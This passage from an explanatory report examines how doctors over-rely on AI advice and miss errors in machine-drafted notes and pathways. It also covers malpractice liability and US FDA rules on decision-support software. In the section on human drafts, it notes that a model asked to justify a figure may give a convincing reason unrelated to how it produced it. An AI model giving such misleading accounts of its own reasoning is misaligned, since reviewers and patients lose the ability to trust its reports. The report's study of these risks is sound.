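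The likely reason is that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. For example, a model could apply another assay's troponin limit of 5 ng/L to a patient in Queensland and cite the European guideline, which contains that figure. A doctor who opens the link and finds the number may become more confident in a wrong answer. Hashim Kareemi's advice to click through to the links is sound, but the doctor also has to check whether the passage applies to this patient and this laboratory.

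A source can support an incorrect answer, although the paper maintains that none truly could have. A superseded guideline can support an outdated treatment word for word, and the Brazilian hospital's misprinted daptomycin dose would have supported a dangerous prescription. Even a careful comparison of the answer with its source would not reveal such errors.

Checking was also easier in the study than it would be on a shift. The software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the physicians had to rate every passage before they could go on. They also could not see the names of the guidelines and the textbook, which a real tool displays, and a famous name might lead a busy reader to skip the passage. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

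The self-reliance figures come from very few decisions. One changed answer would move either percentage by about four points, and the 95% intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value below 0.001, though that test ignores that some decisions came from the same physician. It is less clear whether apparent support caused the lower self-reliance. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already inclined to accept it may have judged the passage generously. The paper proposes settling this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and with no sources at all.

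### How accurate an adviser has to be

CORA helped because the physicians met useful advice far more often than harmful advice, 171 times against 48. The same physicians could lose accuracy with a worse adviser, even if they judged its advice just as well. The net gain is

*A* × *W* − (1 − *S*) × *R*

where *A* is relative AI reliance and *S* is relative self-reliance. *W* is the number of decisions in which the physician is wrong and the adviser right, and *R* is the number in which the physician is right and the adviser wrong. With CORA's figures this is 110 − 17 = 93, and subtracting the six reversals that followed correct advice leaves 87.

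Suppose an adviser is right in the same share *a* of decisions whether the physician is right or wrong. The physicians started with 215 wrong answers and 521 right ones, so *W* is 215*a* and *R* is 521(1 − *a*). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It uses the study's reliance rates and leaves out the six unexplained reversals.

| Adviser's accuracy | Overall reliance rates | Every answer appears supported | No answer appears supported |
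| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +14.4 | +15.6 | +8.4 |
| 70% | +5.6 | +1.9 | +5.3 |
| 60% | +1.2 | −5.0 | +3.7 |
| 50% | −3.1 | −11.9 | +2.1 |

At the overall rates, advice does more harm than good when the adviser is right less than about 57% of the time. That threshold rises to about 67% if every answer comes with a citation that looks supportive, and falls to 36% if none does, because the physicians then reject almost all the bad advice. Convincing citations therefore make a very accurate model more useful but a mediocre one more harmful.

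The break-even point also rises with the clinician's own skill, because a more skilled clinician makes fewer errors that good advice could correct and gives more right answers that bad advice could change. At the overall reliance rates, a physician who is right 90% of the time alone needs advice that is right at least 83% of the time to break even. A tool that helps a junior doctor could therefore make a specialist slightly worse at the same task.

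These figures are illustrations, since the reliance rates come from small groups and are assumed to stay fixed. Doctors who repeatedly catch a model's errors will probably start to ignore its advice. But a model can be accurate on average and still poor on one topic, such as drug doses in kidney disease, and doctors who have learned to trust it on other topics may not notice.

Counting decisions also treats every error as equally serious. The CORA physicians made 4.8 corrections for each reversal. If the average reversal did five times as much harm as the average correction did good, the benefit would disappear. On a chest-pain pathway, a correction that spares one patient a night in hospital doesn't make up for a reversal that sends another home with a heart attack.

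### Explanations

A model can also explain its answer, which should in principle expose faulty reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) could both be due to chance.

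Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors, but in their data, step-by-step explanations did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was itself correct. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage probably came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. In an analysis restricted to cases where all three outputs were right or all were wrong, the format had no significant benefit.

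The ranked list had the worst result, with radiologists agreeing with its first diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases where that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives might be expected to keep doctors from fixing on one answer. The comparison is rough because the model made its errors on different cases in each format (seven with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning). Still, designers should not assume that listing other possibilities will make doctors consider them.

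Explanations seem to affect clinicians less than other people. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* experiment in which primary care physicians and members of the public judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6%, and an answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. Physicians were much harder to mislead. Compared with the answer alone, explanations did not make physicians more accurate, but they did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful in an emergency department, where an unsure doctor can call a colleague.

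AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Experience and time pressure

In most of these studies, experienced clinicians rely less on AI advice, which protects them when the advice is wrong but means they benefit less when it is right. The dermatologists in Küper's study ignored about 90% of the advice that would have corrected them, and those with more experience relied on the AI less. CORA, by contrast, raised average accuracy at every level of experience. Experience is therefore a poor substitute for knowing when a particular tool tends to fail.

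Clinicians may also lose skill if a tool does part of their work. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous bowel growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study cannot rule out other changes over the same period as the cause, but the finding matters for any department whose software sometimes goes down.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. To test the effect of time pressure, they limited the time for half of the images. AI support improved accuracy overall and made up for some of the accuracy that the experts had lost to time pressure when working alone. But in about 7% of cases, faulty AI advice led an expert to replace a correct estimate with a worse one. Time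 pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

The reason seems to be that hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People give outside advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and general practitioners gave AI estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that it counted for more under time pressure. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

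This experiment tested one task on still images, and earlier research on time pressure is mixed, with some studies finding that hurried people rely less on automation. Even so, of these experiments, it is the closest to an emergency doctor's situation. A doctor estimating whether a chest-pain patient is at low or intermediate risk could shift towards a model's figure in the same way.

### Studies that found little bias

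The measured size of the bias depends partly on which decisions researchers count. The 17 harmful switches after wrong advice in the CORA study are 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of those in which a physician who was initially right received wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies across medicine found clinicians accepting wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. A low overall rate is reassuring for a department that uses an accurate tool, but the higher figure is a better guide to what would happen if the tool became less accurate.

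A randomised trial in ordinary care found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compares specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before their appointment with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. We would also expect similar notes if the doctors paid the chatbot little attention.

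Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right about their size, but the evidence that wrong advice can mislead qualified doctors is stronger, because it recurs in mammography, pathology, dermatology and written diagnosis, with different tools and different kinds of error. There is little evidence from emergency medicine. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept answers too early because they are fluent, but bases this on viewpoint and survey papers. An experiment with emergency doctors could use the CORA design, with real interruptions, a limit of three minutes per chart and a chest-pain pathway on the desk. The pathway would give the doctors an independent text to compare with the model's answer, which CORA's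 physicians did not have.

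## Whether reviewers catch errors in a machine-written draft

A pathway helps a doctor check a model's answer only if the pathway is correct. If a model drafted it, its correctness depends on whoever approved the draft. Expert approval is the usual compromise between banning models and trusting them, and EB Medicine already relies on it for its assessment questions. This assumes that experts can find the errors in a text they did not write.

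### How editing differs from writing

Someone who writes a chest-pain pathway from scratch has to decide which patients it covers and where it branches. An editor starts with those decisions already made and tends to check whether each step looks right. If the draft has no instruction for patients who arrive within two hours of their pain starting, the editor has to think of those patients unprompted.

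Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much harder it is for models checking clinical notes to detect omissions than added or altered facts. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had models check each note against a transcript of the consultation. The score was how often a model rated the flawed note below the intact version, with 0.5 equal to chance. Across eight task setups, models scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The researchers think this is probably because an omission leaves no text to point at.

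Checking what is in the draft also takes time. To verify a dose, a reviewer has to find the source, read the passage and decide whether it applies, which can take as long as writing the line. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed more than seven minutes to read a simulated patient record before they could summarise it. Anyone who properly checks a model's summary has to read the record too, so the model saves only the time spent writing.

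Heavy corrections can cancel out the time saved by a machine-written draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of this problem by a team that analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Timothy Burdick, a member of the team, says in Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI* that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than if they had written it from scratch. A busy reviewer can avoid that work by checking only whether the draft sounds plausible.

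### Replies to patients with known errors

The most direct test of reviewers is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes, they asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

- a misspelt medication name
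- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty drafts. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of them, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the problem with the ketoacidosis reply. The physicians missed most omissions and most factual errors, at about the same rate, so they don't seem to share the models' particular weakness.

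Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit history is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the content.

Nine in ten of the physicians said they trusted the drafts. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a better model would make the problem worse, because its rare errors would come after longer runs of correct text. However, the experiment was small, and every physician worked from a draft, so some might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one.

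Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a wrong dose in a fluent sentence may be harder for reviewers to catch than a misheard word, which often makes the sentence look odd.

Reviewers also find more errors when asked to look for them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians evaluating 100 drafts flagged errors in 57. By contrast, one doctor in *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of answers to cataract patients in India, said the AI "didn't make any blunders", although its drafts had occasionally given fasting instructions for general anaesthesia when the operation needed only a local anaesthetic. The two groups read different drafts, but a hospital would still do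 well to ask reviewers to list faults as well as sign off.

Doctors in real clinics often discard or edit machine-written drafts. In a 16-week Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies but kept more than 10% of its text in only 227, a quarter of the total. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in live trials seldom used drafts, nearly always needed to edit them, and did not consistently save time. Much of this editing may concern tone or length, so it doesn't measure how many clinical errors doctors removed.

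None of these experiments tested reviewers of a whole pathway. Pathway reviewers have days rather than minutes and no queue of patients, which should help them, but they have to check how thresholds and branches fit together as well as each line. Their miss rate could be well below the two thirds in Biro's study, but it would be rash to assume it is close to zero.

### Emergency notes and summaries

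Studies of emergency records show what kinds of error a reviewer would have to find. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes of 100 patients who had gone home from a San Francisco emergency department. Emergency residents compared each summary with the original note and found that only 33 had no errors.

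| Kind of error | Share of GPT-4 summaries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | A bedside test for dizziness reported as positive when it was negative |
| Hallucination | 42% | Appointments with two specialists that the note never mentioned |
| Omission | 47% | No mention of a concern about a paracetamol overdose |

These rates are out of date because they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The experiment also caused some of the hallucinations, because the hospital had removed identifying details and GPT-4 invented words to fill the gaps. The harm scores are more useful. The average error scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. One summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Another left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke response. A reviewer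 who has to check dozens of trivial errors may be tired by the time a serious one appears.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited a model's drafts for the same cases at least an hour later. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, although the physicians' familiarity with the cases probably accounts for some of the drop.

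An audit of the 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented item, and the least experienced left it in. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes corresponding to the omissions, physicians had left out the same item, which suggests that many of them thought it unimportant. The other 15 notes included it, but the audit did not report whether those physicians restored it when they edited the draft, which would have been a better test of whether a draft makes people forget things.

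Three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness, they gave the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Editing had made the notes shorter and, by these ratings, slightly less accurate and complete. The raters saw each draft six times, and when Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the differences in correctness could have been due to chance. Even so, a reviewer's edits can make a draft worse as well as better.

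A model also did well against doctors in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026). For 99 patients, emergency physicians compared the treating doctor's one-sentence summary with one by GPT-4o, again without knowing which was which. They rated the model's summaries higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness and usefulness. Overall, they preferred the model's summary 50 times and the doctor's 38 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

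Golchini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the model, because the raters saw only the old notes the model had used, so anything the doctor had learned at the bedside looked unsupported. In early tests, the model also presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and old test results as current ones. Showing it examples reduced these mistakes but didn't eliminate them. They are awkward for a reviewer, who will find the condition or test result in the record and must still notice that the draft has the timing wrong.

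### One published error and many patients

An error in a published pathway can reach far more patients than an error in a single note. If staff used a pathway 10,000 times, for example, and one wrong branch applied to 2% of patients, the error would expose 200 people. A wrong answer to one doctor's question would expose only one patient, unless the model gave other doctors the same answer.

Some doctors will notice the problem and override the branch, so not every exposed patient will be harmed. Correcting the error quickly also limits exposure. If the department takes two years to reach 10,000 uses, about eight patients a month take the wrong branch, and a correction after the first month would spare the other 192 or so.

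If published guidance is used 10,000 times, eight extra hours of checking before publication add less than three seconds per use. If each doctor instead spent one minute checking an answer on demand, 10,000 answers would take 167 hours. A hospital that uses a model for drafting therefore has time for checks that would be impossible on a shift, and has little excuse for leaving them out.

### Ways to improve the checking

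Reviewers might catch more errors if they wrote down the main branches and thresholds before opening the draft. The London clinicians who used Ask Eolas followed a similar rule, but nobody tested the tool without it. The Seoul physicians had also written their own notes first, which may explain why most of them caught the invented splint. Yet their edited notes were closer in wording to the draft (an overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to their own earlier notes (0.69). Reviewers are meant to keep a draft's good wording, so this does not prove carelessness, but it suggests that a reviewer's own version will help only if someone compares it with the draft line by line.

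Checking every claim against its source is more thorough. Tracing 40 instructions in a pathway, at five minutes each, would take a little over three hours. Golchini and colleagues propose that models cite the exact excerpt behind each statement, because emergency doctors are interrupted 12 or 13 times an hour and cannot search a full chart. Excerpts would also save editors time, but, as in the CORA study, an excerpt that only appears to support a claim could mislead.

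Source checks don't catch missing instructions. To find omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. The best conventional set-up detected 8.3%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The fact-listing method still missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes, and it did especially badly when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. Reviewers could try the same approach by hand, listing what a chest-pain pathway must contain and checking that each item appears where staff will need it. Placement matters because a two-hour rule on page 1 may not help a nurse reading the thresholds on page 2.

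Two reviewers can still miss the same error. If two of Biro's 20 physicians, chosen at random, had reviewed each draft separately, both would have missed the ketoacidosis 55% of the time. They would both have missed an error that 13 of the 20 missed 41% of the time. Reviewers with different expertise should do better, since a pharmacist is more likely to notice a misspelt drug and a paediatrician to recognise the sick child. They also need to work separately, because someone who sees a colleague's approval may read less carefully. Williams and colleagues used two independent reviewers and settled disagreements by discussion. The pairs initially agreed on more than 90% of judgements, but agreed least often on omissions.

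A model is cheaper than a second human reviewer, but has so far been less dependable. The two automated checkers in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* flagged errors in 43 and 36 of the 100 drafts, compared with the physicians' 57, and flagged style more often than the physicians did. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. A model could still be useful for finding errors that people miss, provided that nobody assumes a draft is correct because the model flagged nothing.

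An editor could also plant errors in a draft to measure how closely reviewers read. Suppose the editor plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 9 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 60% of both, so roughly 15 real errors existed and 6 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors. The method also fails if the planted errors are too obvious, and the editor must remove every one before publication. Biro's study did not address whether planting errors also makes reviewers more careful.

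### A trial of confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues tested whether a warning about doubtful advice would make physicians more critical. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups, and both diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average across three models from different families.

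Physicians who received the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. In the team's earlier trial, partly wrong advice lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the signals might recover about half of that loss. The comparison is rough, and the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

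The result is promising, but Qazi and colleagues posted it as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review. The interval includes a benefit too small to matter. The two signals appeared together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. The participants were also unusual because they needed at least 10 hours of training in language models to enter, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

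The main risk is that a wrong answer gets a green light because three models agree on it. Models tend to make some of the same mistakes, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini did when they extracted data from surgical studies. Researchers who insert errors may also choose ones that other models can easily detect. An editor checking a draft pathway could use the red and amber lights to decide what to check first, and still check every green line that contains a dose or a threshold.

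### Human drafts also contain errors

Human drafts also contain errors, so it would be unfair to compare machine drafts with perfect ones. Peer-reviewed journals have published thousands of papers with invented references, and a published cancer guideline contained a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public research collections. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. The standard was strict because it counted the omission of facts that a concise note may reasonably leave out, and Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI output. Even so, a hospital that rejects machine drafts because reviewers miss errors should ask how many errors the same reviewers miss in a colleague's draft.

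Researchers could plant errors in a pathway, then tell half the reviewers that a colleague wrote it and the other half that a model did. Comparing how many errors each group caught would measure the effect of trust in the author. The researchers would also need to count the real errors in a set of human and machine drafts to learn how many each kind of author makes.

Such a count would miss one advantage of human authorship. A reviewer who doubts the 3 ng/L cutoff in a colleague's draft can ask where it came from, and a conscientious colleague will have the paper or the committee minutes. A model asked the same question may give a convincing reason unrelated to how it produced the number. A machine draft will have a comparable record only if someone saves the sources and the reasons for each choice while the pathway is being drafted.

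## Who answers for machine-written guidance

A saved record of sources and reasons also matters to a patient who wants to know who was responsible for a wrong dose. Suppose a language model drafts a stroke pathway for a medical publisher and lists the dose of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase as 100 mg for every adult. That is a standard dose for a large clot in the lungs, but the usual stroke dose is 0.9 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 90 mg. An expert reviewer approves the draft, a hospital adopts it, and an emergency doctor following it gives 100 mg to a woman who weighs 70 kg and should have had 63 mg. She bleeds into her brain and is left disabled.

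She cannot sue the model because AI has no legal personality in English law, according to a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group, summarised in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. She would have to sue a person or corporate body, usually for negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, she would need to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable loss.

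Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because alteplase sometimes causes bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose 6% of patients bleed at the right dose and 10% bleed after an overdose. Of every ten patients who bled after the overdose, six would have bled anyway, so the chance that the extra drug harmed this woman is 40%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so on these figures alone she would lose against every defendant. If the overdose raised the risk to 15% instead, the chance would be 60%, which is above that threshold.

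### The developer and the publisher

To hold the model's developer liable, she would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, such as by ignoring the model's known tendency to confuse doses. The developer would reply that it sells a general writing tool, that it warns users to check medical output, and that the publisher's reviewer made the final decision. The evidence that reviewers miss many errors would help her, because it makes a missed error foreseeable.

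Under product liability law, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether a model's output is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida made a preliminary ruling in 2025 that product claims could proceed over defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. A wrong dose in a paragraph of text looks more like an expressed idea than a defect in the app.

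American courts have tended to protect publishers from liability. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by following a treatment in a textbook, and a federal court rejected her claim against its publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. The appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, but said that a publisher may take on that duty. A promise of "100% Expert Clinical Oversight", like EB Medicine's, might count as taking it on.

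The *Winter* court also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A doctor uses a dosing flowchart in much the same way, but it is unclear whether a court would accept the comparison.

SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* reports that in England the taskforce analyses false statements by chatbots mainly as negligent misstatement, in the context of economic loss. Such a claim normally requires that the defendant accepted responsibility towards someone who then relied on the statement. The patient never saw the pathway, so the claim fits her case poorly. Publishers may be among the hardest in this chain to hold liable, although they talk about responsibility more than anyone else in it.

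### The hospital and the doctor

A hospital generally answers for the negligence of the staff it employs, and it can also be at fault itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that hospitals must formulate, adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies. A claimant must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the defective procedure, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. In the stroke case, a pharmacist could have found the wrong dose in minutes, so the hospital would struggle to argue that it could not have known. It is less clear how much checking a court would expect of a hospital that bought the pathway from a reputable publisher, or whether the court would expect more if the hospital knew that a model had drafted it.

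A doctor's duty of care does not depend on the technology used. The UKJT's example, as A&O Shearman describe it, is a radiologist, who owes the patient that duty whether or not AI helps to read the scan. An English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, and whether their view is logically defensible. The hospital's pathway is evidence of accepted practice, but not a complete defence if the error was obvious. Emergency doctors know that alteplase for stroke is dosed by weight, so this doctor would probably struggle to defend a flat 100 mg dose. A subtler error, such as a threshold taken from another assay, would be easier to excuse.

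Medical Protection, which defends doctors, objects that they may be liable for AI errors "despite having little control" over how the system reaches its conclusions, according to Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*. The objection is stronger for an answer generated on demand than for a printed pathway, which a doctor can check against other references before the patient arrives. The UKJT also considers whether a professional can be liable for failing to use AI. If good tools become standard, a doctor who doesn't use them may have to explain why.

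### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* argue that fear of liability pushes doctors towards standard care, so they may reject an unusual dose from an AI system even when it is better. Medical Xpress' *Potential jurors favor artificial intelligence* (2021) describes an experiment on how potential jurors would judge such choices. Researchers gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a standard or nonstandard drug dose and the doctor accepted or rejected it. The patient was harmed in all four stories.

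Participants judged doctors who accepted a standard recommendation more favourably than those who rejected it. But rejecting a nonstandard recommendation gave doctors no extra protection, Healthcare IT News reports. The fear the scholars describe may therefore be exaggerated, at least before a jury. One of the researchers, Stremitzer, suggests in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors use their best judgement about a nonstandard recommendation but accept it when in doubt. He stresses that the study concerns liability once harm has occurred, and that doctors should still act on a strong opinion that the AI is wrong. Accepting when in doubt would be a poor rule for patient safety, and the doctor in the stroke case should look up the dose instead.

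Doctors may face greater legal risk if they miss something an AI correctly flagged than if they had no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports this warning from researchers who asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group heard nothing about AI, and four groups received different information about it. Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes, so a hospital has a reason to keep its tool's error rates on file.

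The order of work also matters to jurors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Health* in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. The patient then received alteplase, which made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result than when the radiologist had read it only once, even though the radiologist missed the bleed either way.

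Participants in these experiments responded to hypothetical cases about advice on one patient, so the results may not apply to a pathway that a whole hospital has adopted. Stremitzer notes that judges decide such cases in Europe.

### The American exemption for decision support

Regulation can catch an unsafe tool before it harms anyone. In the United States, software for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt.

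| Criterion | Applied to a stroke tool |
| --- | --- |
| It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | The tool may use the radiologist's written report but not the scan |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | The patient's weight, a single laboratory result and a guideline all qualify |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | A list of treatment options qualifies, but an instruction to give one drug does not |
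| It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software | The tool needs to show its sources and how they apply to this patient, and the doctor needs time to read them |

The fourth criterion matters most for a language model. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language whom it is for, what information it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and what is missing or unknown about the patient. It should also identify its sources, for instance by a guideline's date or version. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that ranks depression drugs from clinical studies remains a device because it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A chatbot that cited only abstracts could have the same problem.

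FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA's examples of software that counts as a device cover much of emergency medicine. They include software that uses a radiologist's score from a head scan to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should get a specific drug, software that looks for a heart attack in ECG reports and heart enzyme results, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis. A program that applied the Queensland chest-pain form to a patient's results would probably be a device too, although the paper form is not.

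FDA's January revision changed its reasoning more than the result. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA had placed time-critical decisions under the third criterion, a placement that critics said had no basis in the statute, and has now moved them to the fourth. FDA also decided not to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It did not define "clinically appropriate" or "time-critical".

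The second gap is more troublesome for emergency departments. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives a response within 24 hours as an example of the urgency that makes software a device. At a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily make software a device, and neither does use in acute care by itself. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain can escape enforcement, but software that chooses one for back pain after an injury remains a device. By the same logic, a tool that suggests an antibiotic for an ordinary urinary infection might be exempt, but one that suggests an antibiotic for septic shock would not be.

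FDA justifies the rule partly by automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. Cooley complains that the agency still supports this claim with a single 2004 paper written for an aeronautics conference. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports the claim, since time pressure made errors larger but not more frequent. FDA's point about the lack of time for review does not depend on automation bias.

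The official also said at the town hall that software based on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it enables independent review. But the exemption depends on intended use, so a company could describe its tool as unsuitable for urgent decisions and still have many emergency doctors among its users. Using a model to draft the stroke pathway probably falls outside device rules too, since the model wrote a general text and made no recommendation about an individual patient. American device law is therefore strictest about bedside tools that doctors use under time pressure. It leaves publishers and hospitals to check drafts, and they face no device review if they do it badly.

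In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. One idea is that a model developer could file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that this filing would not authorise the model for use in any device, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that FDA's paper changes no policy.

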